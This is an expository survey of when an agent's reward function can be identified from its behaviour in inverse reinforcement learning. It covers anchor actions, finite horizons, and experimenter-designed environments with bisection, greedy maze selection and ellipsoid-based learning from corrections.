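In 2018 Fu, Luo and Levine assumed, as Ng and Russell had in 2000, that the reward depends only on the state. They used this assumption to separate the reward from the value function in a method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. The method trains a classifier to tell the agent's transitions from those of a policy that is learning to imitate it. The classifier's score has the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g is meant to recover the reward and h the value function. Rawat and Rust describe a test in which experimenters disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. A reward learned with this method let the ant find a new crawling gait, while a policy from an earlier adversarial method failed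 completely. Kang shows that when transitions are deterministic and training reaches its optimum, the score converges to log π(a | s), which the observer could have found by counting the agent's choices. Any identification of the reward comes from the assumption that g depends only on the state.

The assumption also needs an environment whose states are all linked, as Fu and colleagues required. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such links connects them. This condition fails, for example, for a worker whose every morning leads to an evening and whose every evening leads to a morning. If we add c to the reward of all morning states and subtract c/γ from the reward of all evening states, each morning's gain cancels against the discounted loss of the evening that follows, so the worker behaves as before. The worker's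 choices therefore can't show whether mornings are better than evenings.

Cao and colleagues found that Fu and colleagues had not stated precisely what role the actions play, and that on some readings linking is not enough. If every transition is possible but the agent has only one action, all states are linked, but there are no choices to observe. In a less trivial case with three rooms, one action always leads to room 2, and the other leads to room 1 or room 3 with equal probability. An agent that values the rooms at 0, 1 and 2 is indifferent between the actions, because both offer 1 on average. An agent that values all the rooms equally is also indifferent, so the two behave identically. The corrected theorem says that linking is necessary and sufficient if transitions are deterministic, or if each state has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible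 next states. The three rooms fail the second condition because they offer only two actions for three possible next rooms.

The hub fails the linking condition because no action leads to w. Since w is linked to nothing, even a softmax agent with a state-only reward reveals nothing about R(w), and the prediction for the blocked passage depended on R(w).

Unlike most assumptions about rewards, the assumption that reward depends only on the state can be contradicted by the observed policy. There are d(k − 1) equations for the d values of v, so most policies admit no solution. With two states, the agent must be equally likely to be in state 2 at the next step whichever state it is in now. If it moves from state 1 to state 2 80% of the time but stays in state 2 only 50% of the time, no state-only reward fits. Cao and colleagues find an equally strict requirement when the state and action are real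 numbers, the dynamics are linear and the reward is quadratic. If the noise does not depend on the state or the action, the agent's average action must completely cancel the effect of the present state. This makes sense because an agent with no penalty for acting has no reason to approach its goal gradually.

Passing the test proves much less, because the even policy passes and the agent may still have the lopsided reward. The assumption also rules out effort, prices and anything else that makes an action itself less rewarding, which is why Rawat and Rust think it is rarely satisfied in economic applications. When no exact solution exists, Cao and colleagues suggest solving for v by least squares, which gives a reward that depends on the action as little as possible in a certain sense. This reward still fits the policy, but it is no longer the only reward that does.

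### A known last step

The agents considered so far never stop. If an agent knows it has a fixed number of steps, and its reward function r(s, a) stays the same throughout, then how its behaviour changes as the end approaches gives information about the reward.

In the two-state example, an agent with a constant reward chooses evenly between staying and leaving on every step. An agent with the lopsided reward and nothing to gain after the final step does the same until that step. On the final step, leaving state 1 would lower its reward by 0.9, and no later gain would make up for the loss. It therefore stays in state 1 with probability e^0.9/(1 + e^0.9), or 71%, and leaves state 2 with the same probability.

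In general, the policy at the last step gives the differences between the rewards of actions in the same state, because no later rewards affect the choice. The policy one step earlier also depends on the difference in value between states with one step left, so it lets us compare rewards across states. In the two-state example, these two steps determine all four rewards up to a constant.

Kim and colleagues prove when a single environment is enough, assuming deterministic transitions and a known starting state. The probability of a trajectory is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the relative frequencies of trajectories give the differences between their totals. Recovering the rewards of single steps means solving linear equations, one for each trajectory, and this requires enough different trajectories. If the agent can get from any state-action pair to any other,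 the reward is identified up to a constant for all sufficiently long horizons when the lengths of the environment's cycles have no common divisor greater than one. Otherwise, it isn't identified for any horizon. The reward of the worker who alternates between mornings and evenings again can't be identified, because all the cycles have even length.

The condition holds if there is at least one place where the agent can stand still, because standing still is a cycle of length one. Kim and colleagues give the example of a neuroscientist who wants to infer how a mouse values cheese, traps and the scent of other mice. They recommend a maze in which the mouse can stay put. An experimenter can run Kim and colleagues' test before collecting any data, and its running time is proportional to the number of links between state-action pairs.

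Cao and colleagues extend the result to random transitions and to any known reward for the final state. They require that the agent can be in any state when it makes its last choice. Each possible sequence of actions gives a list of the expected discounted number of visits to each state. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when these lists span all d dimensions, one for each state. In one of their examples, state A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. The cycles have lengths two and three, and a horizon of seven steps is enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

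Random transitions can make it impossible to infer the reward from the policy. Kim and colleagues point out that if the next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does, an agent that gets an extra reward of 10 in one state behaves exactly like one that doesn't, because neither can make reaching that state more likely.

The claim about the agent is again partly testable. Over T steps the policy supplies up to Td(k − 1) numbers, while an unchanging reward has only dk − 1 unknowns apart from the constant, so many time-varying policies fit no such reward. But the observer must still assume which step the agent treats as the last and how much it values each final state. Suppose the agent with the lopsided reward also expects a final payoff of 1 for ending in state 2 and 0 for ending in state 1. It then chooses evenly on the last step too, and an observer who assumes a final payoff of zero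 will conclude that the agent is indifferent to everything. The data are also harder to collect, because the observer needs many runs that reach the end rather than one long trajectory.

### Few changes or few features

If the reward may change from step to step, the last step is no longer special. The observer can choose a separate function v for every step, which leaves d free numbers per step instead of d in total. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for a reward that explains the policy with as few changes as possible. Their algorithm finds the longest final stretch of steps that a single unchanging reward can explain, then repeats the search on the earlier steps until it reaches the beginning. They prove that it runs in polynomial time and that no reward with fewer changes fits the policy.

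That guarantee covers only the number of changes. Within a stretch, the algorithm picks one of the rewards that fit, and several fit when the environment fails the conditions of the previous kind. The agent's reward may also change more often than is needed to explain its behaviour. Suppose an agent has the lopsided reward until the last step, when its reward is −0.693 in state 1 and 0.307 in state 2, whichever action it takes. It chooses evenly between actions on every step, so the algorithm wrongly returns a constant reward with no changes.

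Their second approach is to assume that the reward at every step is a weighted sum of a few fixed patterns, which the observer doesn't know in advance, and to find the smallest number of patterns that fits. This means minimising the rank of a matrix, which is hard in general, so Shehab and colleagues use a convex substitute. Both approaches rely on Occam's razor, and no policy could contradict either of them, because some reward that fits always has the fewest changes or the fewest patterns.

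Economists more often fix the patterns beforehand and estimate only the weights. Rawat and Rust give the usual requirement, which is to have fewer weights than the d(k − 1) numbers in the policy. This makes the model refutable but doesn't guarantee unique weights. The weights are unique only if no nonzero combination of the patterns equals v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for some v. In the two-state example, one pattern might give rewards of −0.9 for leaving state 1, 0.1 for staying in state 2 and 1 for leaving it. This pattern equals that expression with v = (0, 1), so its weight could be anything. An analyst can check this condition from the transition probabilities before estimating anything.

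### A known reward for one action

The standard assumption in economics is that the analyst already knows the reward of one action in every state, called the anchor action. Write a₀ for that action. Rearranging the formula for r(s, a₀) gives

v(s) = r(s, a₀) − λ log π(a₀ | s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a₀) v(s′).

Everything on the right is known except v. This is the equation for the value of always taking the anchor action, with −λ log π(a₀ | s) added to its reward. It has exactly one solution because γ is below 1. Substituting v into the original formula then gives all the other rewards. Kang presents this as Magnac and Thesmar's theorem. The transition probabilities must be known but need not meet any other condition, and the rewards may depend on actions.

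The best anchors are actions that let the agent quit. Rawat and Rust report a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people who read fiction in instalments. A reader who quits receives nothing more from the series, so the reward for quitting and the value of what follows are both known to be zero. The equation then simplifies to v(s) = −λ log π(quit | s). If readers quit 5% of the time after a certain kind of instalment, being at that point in the story is worth 3.0λ to them.

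Van der Laan and colleagues generalise the anchor from an action to a policy. They need only the average reward in each state under some reference policy. A reference policy that always takes one action gives the ordinary anchor, and a uniform policy with an average reward of zero gives another common convention. The average may also come from separate data with recorded rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) also first estimates the policy and then solves for the normalised reward. According to the paper, if the agent does not follow the softmax model, the resulting reward is still well defined but may differ from the agent's own.

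Researchers disagree about how much an anchor assumes. Kang calls it "a *normalization*, not a restriction", which is right as a statement about fitting behaviour, because whatever anchor rewards the analyst picks, some reward with those values reproduces the policy exactly. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards and possibly wrong predictions while the fit stays perfect. Their view is the better one for anyone who wants the agent's actual reward, since no amount of choice data can reveal a bad anchor if the fit is perfect either way.

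A small error in the anchor can also cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose the lopsided reward is the true one, but the analyst assumes that staying has a reward of zero in both states. The true reward for staying is 0.1 higher in state 2 than in state 1. An agent that stayed forever would accumulate a difference of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, so the analyst's estimate of how much better it is to be in state 2 is off by 1. The analyst concludes that switching and staying have the same reward in each state, when the reward for switching is 0.9 lower than for staying in state 1 and 0.9 higher in state 2. The multiplier 1/(1 − γ) is 10 here and grows with the agent's patience, reaching 100 at γ = 0.99. An anchor is therefore only as reliable as the evidence for it from outside the agent's choices, such as the price of a new engine in Kang's bus example.

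Comparing two policies requires no anchor if the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that, under this condition, every reward in the feasible set gives the same difference in value between any two policies. An analyst can therefore use λ log π(a | s) as the reward to calculate how much better off the agent would be under a different policy in the same environment, even though that reward is almost certainly not the agent's own.

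## How can an experimenter who chooses the environments identify the reward?

Identifying a softmax agent's reward from its behaviour in one environment requires an additional assumption. Amin and Singh instead look for the missing information in the same agent's behaviour across several environments. The experimenter chooses each new environment based on what the agent did in the earlier ones, while the states and the reward R(s) stay the same.

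The agent's true reward lies in every experiment's feasible set, so the experimenter can discard any reward that is missing from even one. At the hub with two exits, suppose the experimenter blocks the direct passage to x and the agent then goes to y. Then 5R(y) ≥ R(w) + 4R(x). If R(w) = 0 and R(x) = 1, R(y) must now lie between 0.8 and 1, whereas the first policy allowed any value up to 1.

More data from the original hub could not have done this. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) conclude that even unlimited evidence of other kinds, such as a person's comparisons between pairs of trajectories, can leave the reward ambiguous if it all comes from one environment. They call the feasible set a "behavioral equivalence class", which is easy to confuse with a term Amin and Singh use for something else.

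### Rewards that no environment can separate

Amin and Singh call two rewards on the same set of states *behaviourally equivalent* if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with those states, whatever the actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. A reward R is equivalent to αR + c for any positive number α and any constant c.

To prove this, take any environment and any policy π, and let W(s) be the worth of arriving in s and then following π, as before. Multiplying R by α multiplies W by α. Adding c to every reward adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to W in every state. The agent collects this extra amount whichever action it takes, so it cancels when we compare actions. The Ng–Russell inequality (P_π − P_a)W ≥ 0 therefore becomes α(P_π − P_a)W ≥ 0, which holds for the same policies.

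Amin and Singh compare α to the choice between dollars and cents, and c to background income that the agent gets for free. To remove both, they put each reward function in a *canonical form* by subtracting its lowest value from every value and then dividing by the range. The reward function (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1), and every constant reward function becomes zero.

They also prove the converse, that two rewards with different canonical forms are never equivalent. If the rewards differ in which states are best or worst, an environment that offers a choice between two of those states distinguishes them. Otherwise they must differ in the value of some state in between. Suppose its value is 0.3 under the first reward and 0.5 under the second. The experimenter can build an environment with two actions, one leading to that state and the other a gamble that leads to the best state with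 probability 0.4 and to the worst state otherwise. Only an agent with the first reward takes the gamble.

Only one further ambiguity remains after every experiment, because a constant reward belongs to every feasible set and therefore to their intersection. An agent with a constant reward is indifferent, so it may behave exactly like an agent whose reward is not constant. Amin and Singh therefore say that an algorithm succeeds at identification if it returns a reward equivalent to the true one whenever the true reward is not constant. If the true reward is constant, the algorithm may return anything. An algorithm identifies a reward to within ε if the canonical forms of its answer and the true reward differ by at most ε in every state.

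Representational unidentifiability consists of the choice of α and c and the constant rewards, and anything else that an experiment leaves open is experimental unidentifiability. This division is reasonable, but it means the experimenter must already believe that the agent wants something. The canonical form of any non-constant reward runs from 0 to 1, so it doesn't show how strongly the agent cares.

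### A tournament between states

The proof of the converse already contains most of an algorithm. Suppose the mouse now lives in a box with eight rooms, and the experimenter can make any action lead from any room to any other with any probabilities. The canonical rewards, which the experimenter does not know, are:

| Room | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

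The first stage finds the best and worst rooms. The experimenter pairs the rooms and gives the mouse two actions, one that keeps it where it is and one that takes it to the partner room. The mouse's total reward is a weighted sum of the two rooms' rewards, and the discounted weights always add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the best plan is to spend every step in the better room. If the mouse stays in room A, then R(A) ≥ R(B), and if it leaves for room B, then R(A) ≤ R(B).

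The policy gives the mouse's choice in every room, so one experiment can compare all four pairs. With the pairs A–B, C–D, E–F and G–H, the winners are A, C, F and G. A second experiment leaves C and G, and a third shows that C is the best. Three more experiments, in which the worse room of each pair advances, show that E is the worst. The two tournaments could share their experiments, because the worst room must be among the losers of the first round.

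### Bisecting the odds

In the second stage, the experimenter makes C and E absorbing. In each of the other six rooms, one action keeps the mouse where it is, and the other takes it to C with probability p and to E with probability 1 − p.

Staying forever is worth R(s)(1 + γ + γ² + …), or R(s)/(1 − γ). Since C gives a reward of 1 at every step and E gives 0, the gamble is worth p/(1 − γ). Staying for a while and then gambling is worth something between the two. The factor 1/(1 − γ) cancels, so the mouse stays if R(s) is greater than p and gambles if it is smaller, and the experimenter does not need to know the discount factor. The comparison would also be the same if the mouse expected the experiment to end after ten steps, because each option has a constant expected reward per step.

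The experimenter starts with p = 0.5 in every room. Each answer halves the range of possible rewards for that room, and the experimenter sets the next p to the midpoint of the remaining range. The search runs as follows for rooms A and D, whose rewards are 0.3 and 0.6.

| Experiment | p in A | Choice in A | Range left for A | p in D | Choice in D | Range left for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
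| 1 | 0.5 | gamble | 0–0.5 | 0.5 | stay | 0.5–1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | stay | 0.25–0.5 | 0.75 | gamble | 0.5–0.75 |
| 3 | 0.375 | gamble | 0.25–0.375 | 0.625 | gamble | 0.5–0.625 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | gamble | 0.25–0.3125 | 0.5625 | stay | 0.5625–0.625 |
| 5 | 0.28125 | stay | 0.28125–0.3125 | 0.59375 | stay | 0.59375–0.625 |

After five experiments, the experimenter knows the reward of every room to within 1/32. The total is at most 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 experiments.

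With d states, each tournament takes log₂ d experiments and the bisection takes log₂(1/ε), each rounded up. Amin and Singh state the total as O(log(d/ε)), which grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of d/ε. For a million states and an accuracy of ε = 0.001, the two tournaments take 20 experiments each and the bisection takes 10, so 50 experiments are enough.

The number of experiments is so small because the search runs in all the rooms at once. From room A the mouse can only stay or go to C or E, so its choice there does not depend on what D is worth, and the experimenter can set different odds in each room. But searching this way requires observing the whole policy. If the experimenter could choose where the mouse starts but saw only its trajectory from there, each run would settle one comparison. The two tournaments would take seven runs each and the bisection 6 × 5 = 30, for a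 total of 44 runs instead of 11 experiments. With a million states, the bisection alone would take about ten million runs.

### The same gamble in decision theory

The second stage adapts a much older method of measuring preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates it with someone who likes a holiday in Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. An experimenter can find out how much they like Bangkok by offering them a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam. If they are indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Frank Ramsey suggested this method in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built their theory of expected utility on it in 1944. Their utilities are unique up to a positive factor and an added constant,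 as are Amin and Singh's rewards.

The experimenter builds the lottery into the transition probabilities and reads the answers for all states at once from the policy. This is new because the experimenter doesn't have to ask the agent anything.

But the prize in the mouse's lottery is a lifetime in one room, so the experiment measures how the mouse ranks permanent stays. A mouse might work hard for a short visit to the larder and still hate being shut in there for good. We can infer the value of a single visit from that ranking only if each visit brings the same reward and the rewards add up over time, both of which the theory assumes.

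The comparison also shows a limit to Amin and Singh's claim that representational unidentifiability is superficial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who have identical preferences over all the holidays and lotteries, even though one finds Cardiff wonderful and the other finds it merely the least bad option. The missing scale doesn't affect predictions of what either person will do, but it matters to anyone deciding which of them should get the ticket to Cardiff.

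### Varying a known reward instead

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) gives a way to recover the scale as well. In its model, a person has an intrinsic reward θ(s), which the observer wants to learn, and each task adds a reward T(s), which the observer already knows. The person behaves optimally for the sum θ(s) + T(s). For example, a driver might always care about pedestrians, which is part of θ, and for now want to park the car, which is the task T.

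An observer who can choose the task rewards needs only one environment. One state serves as a reference, with its intrinsic and task rewards both fixed at zero, and the agent can never leave it. In every other state s, the agent can stay or move to the reference state. It stays if the intrinsic reward θ(s) plus the task reward T(s) is positive and leaves if the sum is negative, so the observer can find θ(s) by bisecting on T(s). If room A has an intrinsic reward of 0.3 and the nest is the reference, the mouse stays in A when the penalty is 0.25 per step but leaves when it is 0.5.

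Amin and colleagues prove that O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations are enough if every θ(s) lies between −1 and 1. Six demonstrations narrow this range to a width of 1/32, however many states there are. The number of states no longer matters because the observer doesn't need a tournament to find the best and worst states. The earlier method needs one because a gamble can only measure a state that lies between its two prizes, whereas a task reward can raise or lower any state to the level of the reference.

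The observer also needs slightly less than the full policy. Knowing how much discounted time the agent spends in each state when it starts from a random one is enough. If the agent spends no time in a state, it leaves that state immediately.

Task rewards remove the ambiguity in scale. Suppose two mice are identical except that one values the larder 0.3 more than the nest and the other values it 0.6 more. With no task reward, both always prefer the larder. With a penalty of 0.5 per step for being there, the first mouse leaves and the second stays. More generally, suppose θ and θ′ differ by more than a constant, and choose the task reward T = −θ′. An agent with intrinsic reward θ′ is then indifferent to everything, while an agent with intrinsic reward θ still prefers some states to others. Two intrinsic rewards therefore give the same behaviour in every task only if they differ by a constant.

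So which ambiguities count as representational depends on what the experimenter can do. No change to the transition probabilities reveals the reward's scale, but a known payment or penalty does if the observer knows what it is worth to the agent. If the second mouse also feels the penalty twice as strongly, it leaves the larder exactly when the first one does, and the observer wrongly concludes that both mice like the larder equally. The known task reward serves the same purpose as the economists' anchor action and has the same weakness.

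Sometimes the observer can vary the task reward but has to accept the environment as it is. Identification can then fail completely, because if the agent's actions don't affect where it goes, no task reward changes its behaviour in an informative way. A less extreme case is the worker who alternates between mornings and evenings. Every plan gives the worker the same discounted time in mornings, so a bonus for mornings doesn't change the worker's behaviour. Amin and colleagues prove that if adding a constant to the reward is the only change that affects the value of every plan equally, some sequence of O(d² log(d/ε)) task rewards identifies θ. The guaranteed accuracy gets worse as the environment comes closer to allowing another such change.

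### What the experiments require

The theorem for freely chosen environments covers only rewards of the form R(s). Suppose the effort of taking the gamble also subtracts a one-off 0.2 from the mouse's reward. The mouse then gambles only if p is at least R(s) + 0.2(1 − γ), so the discount factor no longer cancels. With γ = 0.5, the search in room A converges on 0.4 instead of the correct 0.3, and none of the mouse's choices in that room contradicts the wrong answer.

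The agent must also respond correctly to very small differences. In the fourth experiment, room A is worth 0.3 and the gamble 0.3125. But a mouse that overlooks small differences adds little error. Suppose it always chooses correctly when the room and the gamble differ by more than 0.05, and may choose either when they are closer. The mouse can then choose wrongly only when the gamble is within 0.05 of the room's value, and after a wrong choice one end of the remaining range stays within 0.05 of that value. The final error is at most 0.05 plus the width of the range.

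Random mistakes are much worse. A softmax mouse with λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 almost never chose wrongly in the two-room box. In these experiments, its chance of choosing correctly in room A is 91% in the first, but 54% in the fourth and 56% in the fifth. An experimenter who sees one choice per experiment has only a 13% chance of getting five correct answers for that room. If the first answer is wrong, the search never tests a value below 0.5 again.

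Repeating each experiment and taking the majority choice helps, but the fourth experiment would need about 400 repetitions for the majority to be right 95% of the time. Some search methods handle noisy answers better. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) describes one that always asks about the median of the current beliefs and reduces the expected error exponentially with the number of questions. But that result is for answers corrupted at random, and the paper also describes models in which wrong answers become more common near the threshold. The softmax mouse behaves like this, since its choices approach a coin toss as the gamble approaches the true value.

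Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a guarantee for softmax agents when the observer chooses environments from a fixed set and sees sampled trajectories. The loss from acting on the estimated reward in those environments falls in inverse proportion to the number of trajectories, apart from logarithmic factors. Because this loss grows roughly with the square of the error in the reward, halving the error takes about four times as many trajectories. When the agent is exactly optimal and the observer sees its policy, halving the error takes one more experiment. The logarithmic bound therefore depends heavily on the agent never making a mistake. According to *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all earlier theory on how much data active inverse reinforcement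 learning needs had assumed a perfectly rational expert.

An optimal agent must also know the odds in each new environment before it acts, but a real mouse would have to learn them. To estimate a probability near 0.3 with a standard error of half the gap between 0.28125 and 0.3125, it would need about 860 tries, and someone would have to take it out of C or E after each one. While it is learning, it may gamble out of curiosity, which the experimenter would mistake for a preference. If it remains wrong about the odds, the estimated reward will be wrong too. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) accepts Amin and Singh's two categories of unidentifiability but adds a third for suboptimal agents, and observing these agents in more environments does not necessarily remove it.

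Finally, the experimenter needs complete control over what each action does. A simulation allows this, and so does a laboratory for some choices. But no economist could offer Danish drivers a choice between keeping their present car for life and a gamble between the best and worst cars on the market, and nobody could arrange a transition from old age back to youth. Amin and Singh themselves call it unrealistic to assume that the experimenter can influence the environment arbitrarily, and their simulated experiments allow only changes to the walls of a maze. Moving a wall can change the length of the route to a distant room, but it cannot turn a single step into a gamble between the best and worst rooms. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also work with a limited set of environments, and observe only one trajectory in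 each.

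## What can be learned when the choice of environments is limited?

An experimenter who can only move walls cannot offer the agent a gamble, but can delay its rewards by lengthening a path. At the hub with two exits, suppose the experimenter replaces the direct passage to x with a corridor that takes k extra steps and carries no reward. With a discount factor of 0.8, going to x is then worth 0.8^k × 5R(x), so an optimal agent goes to y if R(y) is greater than 0.8^k R(x). If R(x) = 1, detours of one, two and three steps test whether R(y) is above 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512 respectively.

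Detours measure rewards less precisely than gambles do. With a discount factor of 0.8, no detour gives a threshold between 0.8 and 1, so if R(y) lies in that range, more detours will not narrow it down. The result also depends on the discount factor, which cancelled out when the experimenter could set the odds. If the agent's discount factor is 0.9, a three-step detour tests whether R(y) is above 0.729, but an observer who assumes 0.8 will think the threshold is 0.512.

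Amin and Singh study an experimenter who has to pick from a fixed collection of environments. Trying all of them reveals everything that can be learned from the collection, but if the collection is large or observations are hard to obtain, the experimenter has to choose a few.

### Shrinking the feasible set

Amin and Singh measure progress by the volume of the feasible set, in a space with one axis for each state's reward. An experimenter who thinks some reward functions are more likely than others can instead use the prior probability of the feasible set.

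Their rule is greedy, meaning that it picks one environment at a time without planning ahead. For each environment, the experimenter considers every policy that the agent might show, given the rewards still in the feasible set, and finds the smallest volume that any of them would remove. The rule picks the environment for which this worst-case reduction is largest. At the hub, if R(y) could be anything from 0 to 1, a one-step detour removes 80% of the range if the agent switches to y, but only 20% if it still goes to x. A three-step detour removes at least 48.8% either way, and no other detour guarantees as much. With one unknown reward, the greedy rule is bisection limited to the thresholds that the walls allow.

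Picking the best next step can be a poor strategy in general, but it is reasonable here because the volume removed is *submodular*, meaning that an observation never removes more volume by coming later. This is because each observation rules out a fixed set of rewards, some of which earlier observations may already have ruled out.

Suppose the best strategy is guaranteed to remove a volume OPT with n experiments. At any stage, some environment must then close at least 1/n of the gap between the volume removed so far and OPT, whatever the agent does. Otherwise the agent could respond to each of n experiments in a way that closed less than 1/n of the gap, and because returns diminish, the n responses together would not close it. After B greedy experiments, the remaining gap is therefore at most (1 − 1/n)^B of the original gap, which is less than e^(−B/n). If V is the volume before the first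 experiment, n ln(V/ε) greedy experiments are enough to come within ε of OPT. If ε is 1% of V, that is 4.6 times as many experiments as the best strategy uses.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks when there are many states. Knowing each of 100 rewards to within a tenth of its range leaves 10^(−100) of the volume, and for an ε that small the multiplier is 230 instead of 4.6. A small volume also doesn't imply that every reward is nearly known. If experiments halve the range of 99 rewards and provide no information about the 100th, the volume still falls by a factor of 2^99.

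### A maze with movable walls

Amin and Singh tested the rule on simulated mazes in a 10 by 10 grid, where the experimenter decides which walls to build. One random square gives the agent a reward of 10, five others give 1 and the remaining 94 give nothing. The discount factor is 0.8. The experimenter sees the agent's whole policy in each maze and has to estimate all 100 rewards. The rewards of 1 are hard to find because the agent heads for one of them only where walls put the square worth 10 at least eleven steps farther away, or out of reach.

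The error in these experiments is the largest mistake on any square, averaged over 20 simulations. As a baseline, Amin and Singh showed the observer a single maze and applied Ng and Russell's margin rule. They tried 100 random mazes with ten penalties on the size of the reward, and even the best combination had an error above 5. An observer who found the square worth 10 and guessed zero everywhere else would have had an error of 1.

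Using several mazes worked much better. After 25 rounds, the greedy rule had an error of 0.27. The better of two methods of choosing mazes at random had an error of 0.97, which the greedy rule had matched by round 16. On average, the random mazes gave estimates little better than one that finds the large reward and ignores the small ones, whereas the greedy mazes gave estimates accurate enough to distinguish squares worth 1 from squares worth nothing. The random methods also seemed to have stopped improving, perhaps because typical random mazes provided no further information.

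These simulations only approximate the greedy rule. Nobody can compute the worst case over all possible mazes and rewards, so in each round the program drew ten random mazes, sampled 1,000 rewards from the feasible set and chose the best of the ten mazes. The theorem does not cover this approximation. Encouragingly, choosing among ten mazes was enough to make such a difference.

Observing trajectories instead of the whole policy requires a further shortcut. A trajectory fits every policy that agrees with it on the squares the agent visited, so its feasible set is the union of those policies' feasible sets. Amin and Singh instead filled in the unvisited squares with an arbitrary policy and used only that policy's feasible set. This can exclude the agent's true reward, since the agent might have acted differently on those squares.

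### When someone else sets the tasks

Often the observer cannot choose the environments. Amin and colleagues consider an assistant, a program that acts for a person in a series of tasks that it does not choose and that may be chosen to make it fail. As before, the person maximises an unknown intrinsic reward θ(s) plus a known task reward T(s), but the transition probabilities may now also change from task to task. The assistant proposes a policy for each task. If the person's own policy would do better by more than ε, they object and show how much discounted time their policy spends in each state. Each objection counts as a mistake, and the aim is to limit the total number of mistakes.

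The algorithm keeps track of where θ might lie by means of an ellipsoid, which is an ellipse generalised to any number of dimensions:

1. Enclose all the rewards that θ might be in the smallest possible ellipsoid.
2. In each task, add the task reward to the reward at the centre of the ellipsoid, and propose the best policy for the sum.
3. If the person accepts the policy, change nothing.
4. If the person objects, cut the ellipsoid through its centre, keep the half that contains θ, and enclose that half in a new smallest ellipsoid.

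To see how the assistant knows which half to keep, let c be the centre, and let x and x* list the shares of discounted time that the assistant's policy and the person's policy spend in each state. The assistant proposed the best policy for c + T, so (c + T)·(x* − x) ≤ 0. The person objected, so (θ + T)·(x* − x) > ε. Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives

(θ − c)·(x* − x) > ε.

The task reward has dropped out, and θ must lie on one side of a flat boundary through the centre.

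Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, with unknown rewards between −1 and 1, and a nest with a reward fixed at zero. The possible rewards form a square, and the smallest ellipse around it is a circle centred on (0, 0). In the first task, the assistant must settle permanently in A or B. With no reason to prefer either, it picks A, but the person objects because B is better. This rules out half of the circle. The smallest ellipse around the other half has 77% of the circle's area and is centred on −1/3 for A and 1/3 for B. If the next task offers a bonus of 0.5 for being in A, the assistant picks B anyway. If the person accepts this, the assistant could conclude that B is worth at least 0.5 − ε more than A, but the algorithm doesn't use acceptances.

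With d unknown rewards, each mistake multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). The time shares of two policies differ by at most 2 in total, so replacing θ with a reward within ε/2 of it in every state changes the difference between the policies' values by at most ε. Cuts therefore never remove such rewards, which keeps the volume above a fixed minimum. From these two bounds on the volume, Amin and colleagues derive a limit of 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes, which is O(d² log(d/ε)). With 100 unknown rewards and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 168,000.

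They also prove that any algorithm makes Ω(d log(1/ε)) mistakes in the worst case, meaning at least a constant multiple of d log(1/ε). In their proof, an opponent chooses the tasks and asks about one state at a time. Each task offers a choice between that state and a reference state, with a task reward that makes the two equally good if the state's unknown reward is in the middle of the range the assistant still considers possible. Any assistant gets about half of these tasks wrong, and each answer halves the range for only one state. When the observer chooses the task rewards, it can ask the same questions about all the states in a single demonstration, which is why the number of states didn't matter in that setting. For 100 rewards and ε = 0.01, the proof shows only that an assistant must make at least 125 mistakes on average, so algorithms much better than the ellipsoid method may exist.

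### Few mistakes do not identify the reward

An assistant that makes few mistakes may have learned little about θ. If every task is the same, it can copy the person's first demonstration and never make another mistake, but it will learn nothing more. The theorem also limits how many mistakes the assistant makes but not when it makes them, so a new kind of task may still cause one after a million successes.

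Amin and colleagues show that once no possible task could cause the assistant to make another mistake, its estimate c is within ε of θ in every state. If c were wrong by more than ε in some state, a task with reward −c would make the assistant indifferent between all its options, and it could then choose wrongly between that state and the reference state. But an assistant that cannot choose its tasks cannot guarantee that it will reach this point.

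Some control over the tasks helps. Suppose the observer can choose the task rewards but has to accept the environment. The worker who alternates between mornings and evenings showed that this can fail, and a quantity called *spread* measures how close an environment comes to failing. List the share of discounted time that each policy spends in each state other than the reference state, and subtract the average over policies. The spread is the smallest singular value of the resulting table of numbers. It measures how much the policies vary along the combination of states where they vary least. If the spread is above zero, a suitable sequence of task rewards brings the error in every state down to

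ε √((K − 1)/2) / spread,

where K is the number of policies in the table.

If a mouse has a nest (the reference state) and a larder, and can choose between two policies, this error is ε divided by the difference between the shares of time it spends in the larder under each policy. If the mouse can choose between spending 90% and 10% of its time there, the error is 1.25ε. If the door is so unreliable that the mouse's choice only changes the share from 50% to 51%, the error is 100ε. The theorem guarantees that a suitable sequence exists, but not that the observer can find it. In the proof, the assistant is indifferent between all policies in every task and happens to propose the worst one, which it could not do on purpose without knowing θ.

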